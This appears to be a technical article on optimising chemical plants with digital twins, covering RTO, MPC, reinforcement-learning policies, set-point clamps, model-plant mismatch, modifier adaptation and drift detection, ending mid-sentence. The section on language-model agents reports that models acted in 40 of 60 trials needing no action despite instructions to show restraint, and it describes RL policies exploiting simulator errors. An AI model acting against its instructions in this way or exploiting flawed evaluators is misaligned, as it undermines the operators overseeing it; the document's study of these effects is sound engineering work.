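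Zhu, Cui and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a simulation of a whole plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020). Zhu, Takami and colleagues presented a later version in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), which is designed to keep improving even when engineers choose the training settings poorly. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* reports that FKDPP needs only 30 learning trials.

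### Self-optimising control with online fine-tuning

In self-optimising control, a simple controller holds a combination of measurements constant. The combination is chosen to keep the plant close to its economic optimum without solving a new optimisation problem for each disturbance. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find this combination for a simulated stirred reactor.

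Their controlled quantity is

c = u − f(y),

where u is the opening of the coolant valve and f is a neural network that takes in the reactor and jacket temperatures. A proportional-integral controller, a PID controller without the derivative part, drives c to zero, which brings the valve to the opening that the network recommends. The reward is

r = −u² − 10⁶·(C − C_ref)²,

where C is the concentration of unreacted feed and C_ref its target. The factor of a million is there because typical deviations are only about 0.001. During training, the reward also counts for more towards the end of each run, when the reactor is closer to steady state.

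While the feed temperature varied rapidly, the RL version averaged a cost of 0.84 per step, compared with 0.90 for a network trained on steady-state optima and 3.23 for RTO. The RTO result is a weak benchmark because the researchers calculated one set-point, for a feed at 65.4°C, and used it throughout. A real RTO system would recalculate, but it couldn't keep up with disturbances this fast.

For the fine-tuning test, Zhuo and colleagues trained the policy on a reactor of 7.08 cubic metres, then on one of 6.90. The pretrained policy did better than one trained from scratch. They conclude that online fine-tuning is safe, but both reactors were simulated, the second was only 2.5% smaller, and the reward contained no penalty for a dangerous temperature. Fine-tuning on a real plant would also change the policy after engineers had checked it.

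### How the methods compare

| | RTO | MPC | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | Hours to days | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Computing | A large problem each cycle | A smaller problem at every step | Long training, then very little |
| Limits | Part of the problem | Part of the problem, over the whole horizon | Penalties in training, clamps on the output |
| Explaining a move | Shows which limits hold back profit | Shows the predicted path | Often requires experiments on the policy |
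| New price or limit | Enter it and solve again | Enter it; changed equipment may need new plant tests | Often means retraining |

Explicit limits are an important advantage of real-time optimization (RTO) and model predictive control (MPC), but they apply to the model's predictions, so a wrong model can still cause the plant to violate them.

An RL policy can be an equation instead of a neural network. The one in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) fits into an ordinary function block of the control system. It adjusts a temperature set-point, and it reduced control deviation by up to 37.7%. In one batch it raised the set-point to the maximum to heat the reactor faster, then cut it to the minimum after 100 seconds. An engineer can read the equation, but a control-room operator would still see a set-point that differs from the temperature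 the plant is meant to reach.

### From the optimiser to the valve

Suppose the optimiser calculates a new set-point of 10.9 tonnes of steam an hour when the current one is 10.0. The software first checks that the solver finished, that the measurements were recent and came from working instruments, and, for RTO, that the plant is still steady. If any check fails, the software sends nothing and the set-point stays at 10.0.

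Clamps then limit the size of the set-point and the speed at which it changes:

s_new = s_old + clip(clip(s_req, s_min, s_max) − s_old, −Δ, Δ).

Here s_req is the requested set-point, Δ is the largest change per step, and clip replaces a value outside a range with the nearest end of that range. If engineers allow 9.0 to 10.6 tonnes an hour and changes of up to 0.2 every ten minutes, the request for 10.9 becomes 10.6, which the set-point reaches in three steps.

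*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a simulated reactor and distillation column for testing AI agents, defines a permitted range for each of eight control loops. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that a set-point within its range can still lead the process into unsafe conditions. Clamps can also change only one of several coordinated set-points. If the optimiser raises both steam and reflux but a clamp cuts only the steam, the column runs at a combination the optimiser never evaluated. The optimiser should therefore use the same limits as the clamps.

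The distributed control system (DCS) also has to detect when the optimiser stops. Engineers commonly use a heartbeat, a counter that the optimiser increases every few seconds. If the counter stays the same for too long, the DCS rejects further set-points and switches to fallback control. A program stuck on old measurements can keep counting, so the heartbeat doesn't replace the check on the age of the data.

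The optimiser takes over a loop through a handshake, the details of which vary between control systems. Typically, the control-room operator enables remote set-points, and the DCS checks the loop and the heartbeat and signals that it is ready. The optimiser copies the current set-point as its starting value and requests control. The DCS then changes the loop's mode and confirms the change. After each write, the optimiser reads the set-point back to check whether a clamp or a person has changed it.

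The valve shouldn't jump when a loop changes mode. In OperAItor, a controller's output is b + K_p·e + I, where b is a constant, K_p is the gain, e is the present error and I is the accumulated correction. When the loop goes from manual to automatic, the software sets

I = u_manual − b − K_p·e.

Suppose the valve is 55% open, the bias b is 50%, the gain K_p is 2% per tonne an hour, and the flow is 0.4 tonnes an hour below its set-point. Then the integral term is I = 55 − 50 − 0.8 = 4.2, and the automatic output starts at 55%. If the integral term started at zero, the valve would drop to 50.8% open, even though the column needs more steam.

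Even an accepted set-point may not have the intended effect. In OperAItor, valve commands pass through the simulated safety instrumented system (SIS), which can override them, and a faulty valve may not move as commanded.

### Writing valve positions directly

In the opening example of the column, the software wrote a flow set-point and a PID controller moved the valve. If the steam supply pressure drops, the flow meter reads low and the controller opens the valve further within seconds. If the software sets the valve position directly, it has to make this correction, and the flow stays low until its next calculation. If the software stops, a PID controller keeps the flow at the last set-point, but without one the valve stays at a fixed opening and the flow drifts. Direct valve control therefore needs faster measurements and calculations, limits on the valve opening, and another controller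 or a person ready to take over.

In the 35-day test at a JSR chemical plant, FKDPP sent valve positions to the DCS through OPC, a standard interface for plant data. The existing interlocks stayed in place. FKDPP replaced manual control, since staff had set these valves by hand after PID and advanced control hadn't worked there. Yokogawa also describes versions that enter set-points or only suggest them to a person. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, a 2019 study on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, kept the PID controller and trained an RL agent to choose the controller's set-point after a change in ethylene pressure.

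### Where language models enter

A language model can help people use a twin without itself controlling anything. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), for example, describes a model connected to a commercial simulator so that engineers can use the simulator in ordinary language.

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant in use at two gas power plants that helps engineers find the cause of alarms and emergency shutdowns. Ordinary software traces the control logic behind an alarm, and a language model explains the result. An earlier version let the model plan its own searches. Replacing those searches with eight fixed operations raised the correctness score, which another language model assigned, from 85% to 94% and cut the median response time from 14.2 to 4.8 seconds.

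When Fu and Gabriel replayed a shutdown from October 2025, the assistant traced it to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. Stored plant data then showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. The assistant can read plant data but can't write to the control system. Fu and Gabriel haven't measured whether it helps staff respond faster.

Controlling equipment directly is harder. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used GPT-3.5 to set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The average temperature error was 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for a PID controller. Each decision took 34 seconds on average, during which the heaters kept changing temperature. In some calculations, the models they tested ignored heat loss or gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter.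 Newer models are much more capable, but a PID controller needs almost no computing for this job.

When researchers use a language model to help control a plant, they usually place it above the existing controllers. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) have the model propose an action, which a separate program checks against fixed rules or simulates on a digital twin. If the program rejects the action, the model can try again, but after a set number of failures an engineered fallback takes over. They recommend logging every proposal, keeping the model version fixed and replaying recorded faults before each update.

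OperAItor compares several such checks across 20 simulated fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. Three of the four language models reduced this to between five and eight when their actions were validated. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without any check, seven with fixed rules, and 15 when a language model judged the proposals. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single action that could have kept the plant running. The simulation paused while the language models ran, and the twin matched the plant exactly, so the test does not measure the effects of delay or of errors in the twin.

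In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave newer language models control of set-points on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The models had to keep within limits on the size of each change and the time between changes, and they couldn't set valve positions directly. Claude Sonnet-5, at high reasoning effort, kept the plant running in all 39 trials, whereas basic control alone did so in 24. Full conventional control also kept it running in all 39 and produced more, averaging 1,123 cubic metres against Claude's 999. A simple nine-rule script also kept the plant running every time, but it produced less than the language models.

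Across all four configurations, the models also acted in 40 of the 60 trials that needed no action, even though they were instructed to show restraint and a forecast showed what would happen if they did nothing. Only three of the 156 trials ended in a shutdown. The checks simulated each proposed action separately for six hours, but the effects of several acceptable moves could build up over 10 to 22 hours until a vessel overfilled or ran low.

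The information given to the models also affected the result. In one test, the target for product composition changed, but the summary of plant data listed the target and the measurement without the difference between them. Claude Sonnet-5 took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points.

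## When the model's best operating point is wrong for the plant

A clamp on a set-point can limit the harm from a bad decision, but it doesn't help the optimiser find a better one. If the twin and the plant respond differently to the same action, which engineers call model-plant mismatch, the optimiser can solve its problem correctly and still send the wrong set-point. Even a new twin has some mismatch, which can grow as equipment ages.

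An example reactor has one set-point, the feed rate u in tonnes an hour. Its real profit, in thousands of dollars a day, is 10u − u². Its real temperature, in kelvin, is 300 + 10u and must not exceed 355. The model gives the profit as 12u − u² and the temperature as 300 + 8u.

| Feed rate u | Real profit | Model's profit | Real temperature | Model's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 340 | 332 |
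| 5 | 25 | 35 | 350 | 340 |
| 5.5 | 24.75 | 35.75 | 355 | 344 |
| 6 | 24 | 36 | 360 | 348 |

The model's profit peaks at u = 6, where the slope of its profit curve, 12 − 2u, is zero. The model predicts a temperature of 348 K there, which is within the limit, so the optimiser sends u = 6 to the plant. The real reactor then earns $24,000 a day and heats up to 360 K, 5 K above the limit. The true optimum is u = 5, where the reactor would earn $25,000 a day at 350 K. The mistake costs only $1,000 a day in profit, so the overheating is the bigger problem.

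### Accurate predictions and wrong slopes

An optimiser compares operating points, so it needs a model that gets the differences in profit between them right. A model that overstated profit by 20 at every feed rate would predict profit less accurately than the one in the table, whose error is 2u. It would still find the plant's peak at u = 5, because adding a constant to a curve doesn't move its peak. To enforce a limit, however, the model has to get the value itself right, which here means the temperature near 355.

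Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) found this difference on a simulated polymer reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. They trained two neural networks to predict the cost of a control action, then used each network's slopes to adjust the actions of a learned policy. An ordinary network explained 99% of the variation in cost. The other was constrained to be convex in the actions, so its cost curve was bowl-shaped with no false low points, and it explained only 73%. Over 100 runs, adjustments based on the less accurate network lowered the cost more reliably. The ordinary network's slopes were weak, and for the coolant temperature they often pointed the opposite way. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers commonly judge fast surrogate models by their offline accuracy, without checking the decisions those models lead to.

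Searching for the most profitable operating point makes the model's errors worse, because the optimiser picks whichever point looks best, and a point can look best because the model overestimates its profit. Suppose 100 operating points are equally profitable and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1,000 a day. On average, the model will overestimate the profit of the best-looking point by about $2,500 a day. With only ten points, the average overestimate is about $1,500 a day.

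*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured a similar effect in robot control, where a planner searched for actions that a learned scoring model rated highly. Searching harder lowered the true result on all but one task. With a perfect scorer, it maintained or improved the result on all but one. The usual checks on held-out data gave no warning. The error was in the learned score rather than in a model of the equipment, as in the reactor, but the search exploits both kinds of error in the same way.

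### Why refitting may not help

Each cycle of real-time optimisation (RTO) refits the model to plant data, which corrects the mismatch if the software can adjust the right parameter. For example, a model might predict a profit of a·u − u², where u is the operating setting and a is the parameter the software adjusts. If the plant earns 24 at u = 6, then 6a − 36 = 24, so the refit gives a = 10. The model's predicted profit is now highest at u = 5, so the software chooses that setting next.

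Now suppose the engineers treat the 12 as known and let the software adjust the other coefficient, b, in the model 12u − b·u². No value of b reproduces the real curve, so the model's structure is wrong. The first fit, 72 − 36b = 24, gives b = 1.33, and the optimiser moves to u = 12/(2b) = 4.5. The second fit gives b = 1.44 and u = 4.15. The cycle settles at u = 4 with b = 1.5.

At that point the model predicts a profit of 24, exactly what the plant earns, and a slope of zero. An engineer who compared predicted with measured profit would find nothing wrong. But the plant's real slope is 10 − 2·4 = 2, so feeding more would still raise profit. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes this outcome in general terms. Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008), in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization*, say it is "anybody's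 guess" where such a scheme ends up, if it settles at all. The fit minimises prediction error, which may have little to do with profit or limits.

Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, developed ways to check for this problem and tested them on two simplified versions of the reactions in the Williams-Otto plant, a standard test case. A model is adequate if the optimiser would stay at the plant's true optimum after the model is refitted there. In the example, fitting the model at u = 5 means solving 60 − 25b = 25, which gives b = 1.4. The optimiser would then move to u = 4.29, so the model is inadequate. Setting b to 1.2 would give the right feed rate, but the fit doesn't produce that value because it matches only the profit, not its slope.

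On a real plant nobody knows the true optimum in advance, so engineers can run this check only on assumed cases. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) says that the conditions under which refitting works are difficult to achieve and to verify.

### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation keeps the model's parameters fixed and adds corrections to its profit and limits. According to Marchetti and colleagues, it grew out of a method Roberts proposed in 1979, which corrected the slope of the objective but still refitted the model's parameters.

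Write P for the model's profit, P_p for the plant's and u_k for the current set-point. The optimiser replaces P with

P_m(u) = P(u) + ε + λ·(u − u_k),

where ε = P_p(u_k) − P(u_k) is the measured difference in value and λ = P_p′(u_k) − P′(u_k) is the measured difference in slope. At u_k, the corrected curve has the same height and slope as the real one.

At u = 6, the plant earns 24 and the model predicts 36, so ε = −12. The real slope is 10 − 12 = −2 and the model's is 0, so λ = −2. The corrected profit is

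12u − u² − 12 − 2·(u − 6) = 10u − u².

Correcting the temperature model by 12 in value and 2 in slope turns 300 + 8u into 300 + 10u. The optimiser now chooses u = 5. One step is enough in this simple case because the model's curvature was already right.

With the wrong curvature, the correction takes longer to reach the plant's optimum. The refitted model with b = 1.5 settled at u = 4, where the plant's slope is 2 and the model's is 0. The first correction moves the choice to 4.67, the second moves it to 4.89, and the sequence approaches 5. It can't settle at any other point away from the limits, because the corrected slope must be zero wherever it stops, and the corrected slope equals the plant's slope by construction, so the plant's slope must be zero there too. A similar argument covers points on a limit.

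This doesn't guarantee that the sequence will settle. If the model's curve is too flat, each correction overshoots. With b = 0.4, the first step goes from 6 to 3.5, further from the optimum than before. Engineers therefore often apply only a fraction K of each step:

u_(k+1) = u_k + K·(u* − u_k),

where u* is the optimiser's choice. With K = 0.5, the feed rate goes from 6 to 4.75 and then to 5.06. Another safeguard, a trust region, restricts the search to a small range around the current point. If the plant gains much less than predicted, the software returns to the old set-point and shrinks the range. But the plant has to try the new point first, and neither safeguard ensures that it stays within its limits on the way.

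The model's profit curve still has to bend downwards. If it bends upwards, it has no peak, and the optimiser runs to a limit. Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, argue that having the right shape matters far more than accuracy. Matias and Jäschke, in *Online model maintenance via output modifier adaptation*, also use the corrections to choose the candidate model whose structure is most consistent with current plant data.

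### Correcting values only

Chachuat and colleagues describe a simpler method, constraint adaptation, as common industrial practice. It corrects the model's values for the limited quantities but doesn't correct any slopes. In the example, adding the measured 12 kelvin changes the temperature condition to 312 + 8u ≤ 355, which gives u = 5.375. The next correction gives 5.53, slightly over the limit, and the sequence settles at 5.5. The reactor then runs at exactly 355 kelvin and earns 24.75, only 0.25 less than at the true optimum, because the model still overstates the gain from more feed.

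The most profitable operating point is often where several limits meet, and correcting the values of those limits can then be enough to find it. Marchetti and colleagues report an experiment on a commercial fuel-cell unit that makes up to 1.5 kW of electricity from methane. The software corrected its limits every five minutes. At a constant 1 kW, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64.5% in half an hour and settled at 64% after two hours. When demand rose to 1.25 and then 1.5 kW, a different combination of limits determined the best operating point each time, and the simplified model still identified it.

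### The cost of measuring slopes

Plants have thermometers and flow meters, but no instrument measures how profit would change with a little more feed. The usual way to find out is to change the feed rate, wait for the plant to settle and compare:

slope ≈ [P_p(u_k + h) − P_p(u_k)] / h.

From u = 6, a step of h = −0.1 raises profit from 24 to 24.19, so the estimated slope is −1.9, close to the true −2. But if each profit figure has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 ($100 a day), the error in the slope has a standard deviation of 0.1·√2/0.1 = 1.4, nearly as large as the slope itself. A bigger step of −0.5 reduces that standard deviation to 0.28, but the estimated slope becomes −1.5 because the curve bends, and the optimiser would then choose 5.25 instead of 5.

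Each set-point needs its own test, so if a plant takes four hours to settle, measuring the slopes for ten set-points takes 40 hours, and the feed may change before the tests are finished. Yip and Marlin found that the periodic experiments needed for a simplified model can significantly reduce profit, whereas an updated, detailed model tracked large disturbances quickly. Chachuat and colleagues cite work in which plain refitting did better than a slope-correcting method when measurements were noisy. A better model is therefore still useful, even with a method that can tolerate a poor one.

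Several methods reduce the number of tests. Marchetti (2009) estimates slopes from operating points the optimiser has already tried, and restricts the next point so the estimate stays accurate. Other methods measure slopes only in the few directions that matter most.

Marchetti and colleagues used the second approach on a 2.5-square-metre kite that flew figures of eight on a 35-metre line. They corrected the slopes for only two quantities, the height and curvature of the path, and averaged the line tension over seven loops before each update because the wind varied so much. The average tension, their measure of efficiency, rose from about 80 to 135 kilograms. It fell back to about 80 when they returned to the original path at the end, so a change in the wind is unlikely to explain the gain. But the original path was high and narrow, which left plenty of room for improvement.

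### Safety margins on limits

Engineers can also set the optimiser to stay further from a limit than the equipment requires. This margin, or back-off, has to cover the model's error, which may be larger than the observed violation. After the reactor overshot its limit by 5 kelvin, an engineer might add a 5-kelvin margin. The optimiser would still choose u = 6, because the model predicts 348 kelvin there, below the new limit of 350. The margin must be 11 kelvin to lower the feed rate to 5.5 and the real temperature to the actual limit of 355.

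Too large a margin reduces profit. With a margin of 20 kelvin, the highest permitted feed rate is 4.375 and the profit falls to 24.6. In plants where profit keeps rising up to the limit, every extra degree of margin reduces profit.

If the software uses measurements to correct the predicted temperature, the margin can be smaller because it only has to cover the remaining error and normal variation. If the temperature is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin, a margin of 1.645 × 2 ≈ 3.3 kelvin keeps it below the limit 95% of the time. The feed rate can then go up to 5.17, which still allows the optimum of 5. Where even brief violations are unacceptable, 95% isn't enough, and the plant also needs hard limits outside the optimiser.

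Chachuat and colleagues recommend getting the limits right before the slopes. For small model errors, failing to track a limit loses profit in proportion to the error, while a wrong slope loses profit in proportion to the square of the error. At the reactor's peak, a feed rate that is off by 0.5 lowers profit by 0.25, but one that is off by 0.1 lowers it by 0.01.

### Policies that exploit simulator errors

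Reinforcement learning (RL) can have the same problem during training. If the reward in the simulator is 36 for u = 6 and 35 for u = 5, the policy is trained towards u = 6, although in the plant the reward is 24 for u = 6 and 25 for u = 5. More training on the same simulator only makes the policy better at exploiting the simulator's errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this precise. Let J_plant(π) be the expected long-term reward of policy π on the plant, and J_sim(π) its reward on the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

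J_plant(π) > J_plant(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π).

Holding u at 5 and holding it at 6 are such a pair. The paper proves that, in a large enough set of policies, almost any imperfect simulator ranks at least one pair in the wrong order. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and doesn't show that training will find the pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to keep the problem within a chosen tolerance.

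Some experimental evidence is consistent with a short horizon helping. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. The comparison covered one task, with ten test runs for each of three trained versions.

### Randomised simulators

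One remedy is to vary the simulator during training so that the policy can't rely on any single version. Suppose engineers know only that each unit of feed raises the temperature by 8 to 11 kelvin, and they train a policy to respect the limit across that range. Unless the policy can infer the actual value from measurements, it has to allow for 11, and 300 + 11u ≤ 355 gives a feed rate of u = 5. Extending the range to 14 would cut the feed rate to 3.93 and the real profit to 23.9.

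*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a 2026 survey, reports that two groups trained policies this way and ran them on real particle accelerators with little or no further training. But randomisation covers only the variations that engineers think to include. If the simulator leaves out a side reaction, varying its other parameters won't necessarily prepare the policy for it.

### Conservative policies

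Another approach is to train the program on the plant's records instead of a simulator. The program then has to estimate the value of actions nobody has tried, and it tends to exploit its own errors by picking the actions it overestimates. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the estimated value of actions outside the records. If the reactor had only run between u = 3 and 4.5, a policy trained this way would avoid 6, but it might never find 5 either.

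*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) combines a learned estimate of long-term reward with penalties for abrupt moves and for leaving the range of past data. In each of two simulated tasks, a reactor start-up and a change of paper grade, its average reward over 100 runs was higher than that of the best run in the historical data. However, those data came from simple controllers with randomly chosen settings, a weaker standard than a well-tuned plant.

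Implicit Q-learning, an established method that avoids evaluating untested actions, did worse than the historical controllers on the start-up. In the convex-network study, it came close to the best historical runs when the reactor changed to a higher grade, so its success seems to depend heavily on the task and the set-up. The same study also tested a policy that only copied past control. This policy scored 4.7 on a scale where 0 is the worst historical run and 100 the best, and corrections from the convex network raised the score fourteenfold.

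### Online fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training on the real plant. According to the accelerator survey, it is particularly useful where real data are expensive but can still be collected. The evidence from process control is thin. Zhuo and colleagues showed only a learning curve for their fine-tuning test, without average costs.

Fine-tuning has the same practical drawback as modifier adaptation. To learn that u = 5 works better than u = 6, the policy has to try different feed rates on a noisy plant, and some of them will be worse than the one it started with.

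## Drift, faulty sensors and false data in live operation

Real equipment changes while the optimiser is running, unlike the example reactor, whose profit curve stayed the same. Suppose the catalyst ages until the reactor earns 8u − u² instead of 10u − u². The best feed rate falls from 5 to 4 tonnes an hour. An optimiser still using the old curve stays at 5 and earns $15,000 a day instead of $16,000. Engineers use the term drift for this gradual loss of agreement between twin and plant. Malik and Wicmandy (2026) describe in *Next-gen digital twins* how small deviations in refinery models build up and are mistaken for normal variation, while operating targets move away from the plant's true limits. Both work for KBC, a Yokogawa company that has a commercial interest in selling the remedy.

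### How drift looks in the data

| Source | What changes | What the data usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Deposits build up on a heat exchanger | A controlled temperature stays at its set-point, but the heating stream slowly gets hotter |
| Catalyst ageing | The reaction slows down at a given temperature | Conversion slowly falls, or the reactor temperature rises if a controller holds conversion constant |
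| Feed change | The raw material has a new composition | Several readings shift together, often when a new tank or delivery comes in |
| Instrument bias | The reading changes but the plant doesn't | One reading disagrees with laboratory samples, nearby instruments or the mass balance |
| Maintenance | Equipment or an instrument suddenly performs differently | A step on a known date, often in the opposite direction to the earlier drift |

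Controllers hide much of this by compensating for it. The heat transferred in an exchanger is Q = U·A·ΔT, where U is the heat transfer coefficient, A the surface area and ΔT the average temperature difference between the two streams. If deposits reduce U by 20%, the exchanger needs a ΔT of 25 K instead of 20 K to transfer the same heat. A controller that holds the cold stream's outlet temperature constant will therefore make the hot stream hotter, so the deposits can't be detected from the outlet temperature alone.

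A biased sensor inside a control loop is even harder to spot. Suppose a temperature sensor near the bottom of the methanol column starts to read 3 K low. The controller adds steam until the reading returns to its set-point, which leaves the tray 3 K too hot. The temperature reading now looks normal, and only the steam flow has changed. A colder feed would also raise the steam flow without changing the temperature reading. A laboratory sample can help to distinguish the two causes, because a tray that is too hot leaves less methanol in the water than the twin predicts.

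### A faulty meter and a hidden leak

Data reconciliation spreads one meter's error over the others, so drift in a single instrument can distort the whole twin. In the earlier example, a pipe with a true flow of 100 tonnes an hour splits into branches carrying 60 and 40. If the meter on the larger branch drifts up to 66, reconciliation returns 102, 64 and 38, and a twin fitted to these values would put the larger branch's share of the flow at 62.7% instead of 60%.

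Reconciliation can also hide a real loss. If 100 tonnes enter, 6 leak out and the outlet meters correctly read 57 and 37, the method adjusts the three readings to 98, 59 and 39. These figures balance, so the twin shows no leak.

Engineers should therefore check the imbalance before they reconcile the readings. If each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 tonne an hour, the imbalance has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.7 tonnes an hour, and a gap of 6 tonnes an hour is hard to dismiss as noise. Slow drift takes longer to find. A meter that drifts by 0.1 tonnes an hour each day needs about 52 days to move the imbalance by three standard deviations. Averaging 25 readings cuts the random error to a fifth, so the same drift reaches that threshold after about ten days.

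### How feedback hides the plant's behaviour

A twin that learns from a plant under automatic control has a deeper problem. Let y(t) be the deviation of a tray temperature from its set-point and u(t) the deviation of the steam flow from its usual value, and suppose

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t).

Here a is the fraction of a deviation that persists to the next step, and b is the effect of the steam. A simple controller applies u(t) = −k·y(t). Substituting this gives

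y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t).

The data therefore determine a − bk, but not a and b separately. If the real column has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and k = 0.8, then a − bk = 0.5 and each deviation halves at every step. A model with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 also gives 0.5 and matches the records equally well. If an optimiser then takes over the steam flow and holds it 1 tonne an hour higher, the temperature settles b/(1 − a) higher, which is 5 K on the real column and 0.83 K in the model.

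Feedback can also lead to a wrong diagnosis when the plant changes. Suppose a fault halves the effect of the steam, so that b falls to 0.25 and a − bk rises to 0.7. If the software can adjust only a, it will raise a to 1.1 to match the data. The twin then models a column whose temperature would run away without control, although the actual fault is weak heating.

Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through an equivalent example and gives two remedies. Engineers can add an independent test signal r to the steam, so that

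y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + b·r(t),

and the response to r gives b. Or they can switch the controller between two settings. With k = 0.4, the deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each step instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.2 equals b·(0.8 − 0.4), so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Both methods disturb production a little. Changes that an optimiser makes can help too, but those it calculates from the same measurements may add much less information than an independent test.

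Known physics can sometimes replace outside test signals. In *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated heat exchanger whose controller compensated for fouling. They showed that, without outside test signals, the operating records couldn't determine the complete model but could determine the heat transfer coefficient, U, if the flows, volumes and heat capacities were known. They built the energy balance into a neural network and trained it on 1,800 data points from 30 runs, and it estimated U well. Their proof covers only a proportional controller, and they leave open whether it extends to the PI and PID controllers that plants commonly use.

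Random disturbances add a further error. When the column is cold, the controller adds steam, so the records show high steam flows together with low temperatures. In the example, u = −0.8y, so a model based only on the correlation between simultaneous readings would predict that each extra tonne of steam cools the tray by 1.25 K. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) include a case with 10,000 measurements from a controlled process. A model with a suitable description of the noise came very close to the true system, while one without it was very different.

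More data doesn't necessarily fix this, because a direct fit to feedback data can miss the true plant even with infinitely many measurements, as *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) instead models how the whole loop responds to an outside signal, then uses the known controller to work out the plant's behaviour. Enqvist cautions in his lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, that any error in the assumed controller, including a limit it has reached, makes this kind of estimate less accurate. That matters in a plant where clamps often change what the optimiser requests.

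Engineers can sometimes fit a twin correctly using data from a plant under feedback control. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions under which the loop's own data are enough, without an outside signal. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) shows that some standard methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that feedback doesn't necessarily make the estimates less accurate. Engineers need to check which case applies to their plant before they let software refit a twin on routine operating data.

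### Delays, stale readings and competing optimisers

Accurate measurements can still cause control problems if they arrive late. Suppose the methanol content of the water rises 1 percentage point above target, and at each step the software makes a correction sized to cancel the latest reported error. With up-to-date readings, one correction is enough. If each reading arrives one step late, the software corrects the same error twice, and the deviation cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 without settling. Halving each correction makes the swings die out but slows the response. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, lists cloud connections as a possible source of delay.

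A frozen reading is worse because it stays the same however much the software corrects the process. If the reading sticks above its target and the software adds 0.2 tonnes of steam an hour at each step, the flow is 2 tonnes an hour too high after ten steps unless a clamp stops it. A check on the age of the data may miss the fault, since a stuck instrument can keep sending the same value with a fresh timestamp. Real measurements normally fluctuate a little, so software can also raise an alarm when a reading stays exactly the same for too long.

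Two optimisers can each work correctly and still upset the plant together. Suppose two units share a boiler that can supply 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and they currently use 8. Each optimiser detects the spare 2 tonnes and raises its unit's use by that amount, so demand rises to 12. Each then detects a shortage of 2 tonnes and cuts its unit's use by 2, so demand falls back to 8 and the cycle repeats. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the spare steam between the units or by making one optimiser act much more slowly than the other. If they don't, software that refits either twin may also mistake the effects of the other unit's changes for drift and adjust parameters that were right.

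### Testing for drift

The most direct test uses the residual, which is the measured value minus the twin's prediction. A common chart raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. It catches large, sudden faults quickly. But when slow drift has shifted the average by one standard deviation, only about one reading in 44 crosses the line. A cumulative sum chart is more sensitive because it adds up small deviations:

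S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t/σ − 0.5),

where r_t is the residual and σ its normal standard deviation. Without drift, the sum keeps falling back to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, it grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches a typical alarm level of 5 after about ten readings. Engineers run a matching sum for downward shifts.

Residuals become less useful if software keeps refitting the twin, because each refit shrinks them. Engineers then need to chart the fitted parameters as well. A heat transfer coefficient that falls for months and jumps after cleaning is consistent with fouling. A negative fitted heat loss on a hot column is physically impossible, so either a measurement or the model must be wrong.

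Other tests compare live data with the data used in training. The population stability index (PSI), which originated in credit scoring, divides a signal's range into bands and calculates

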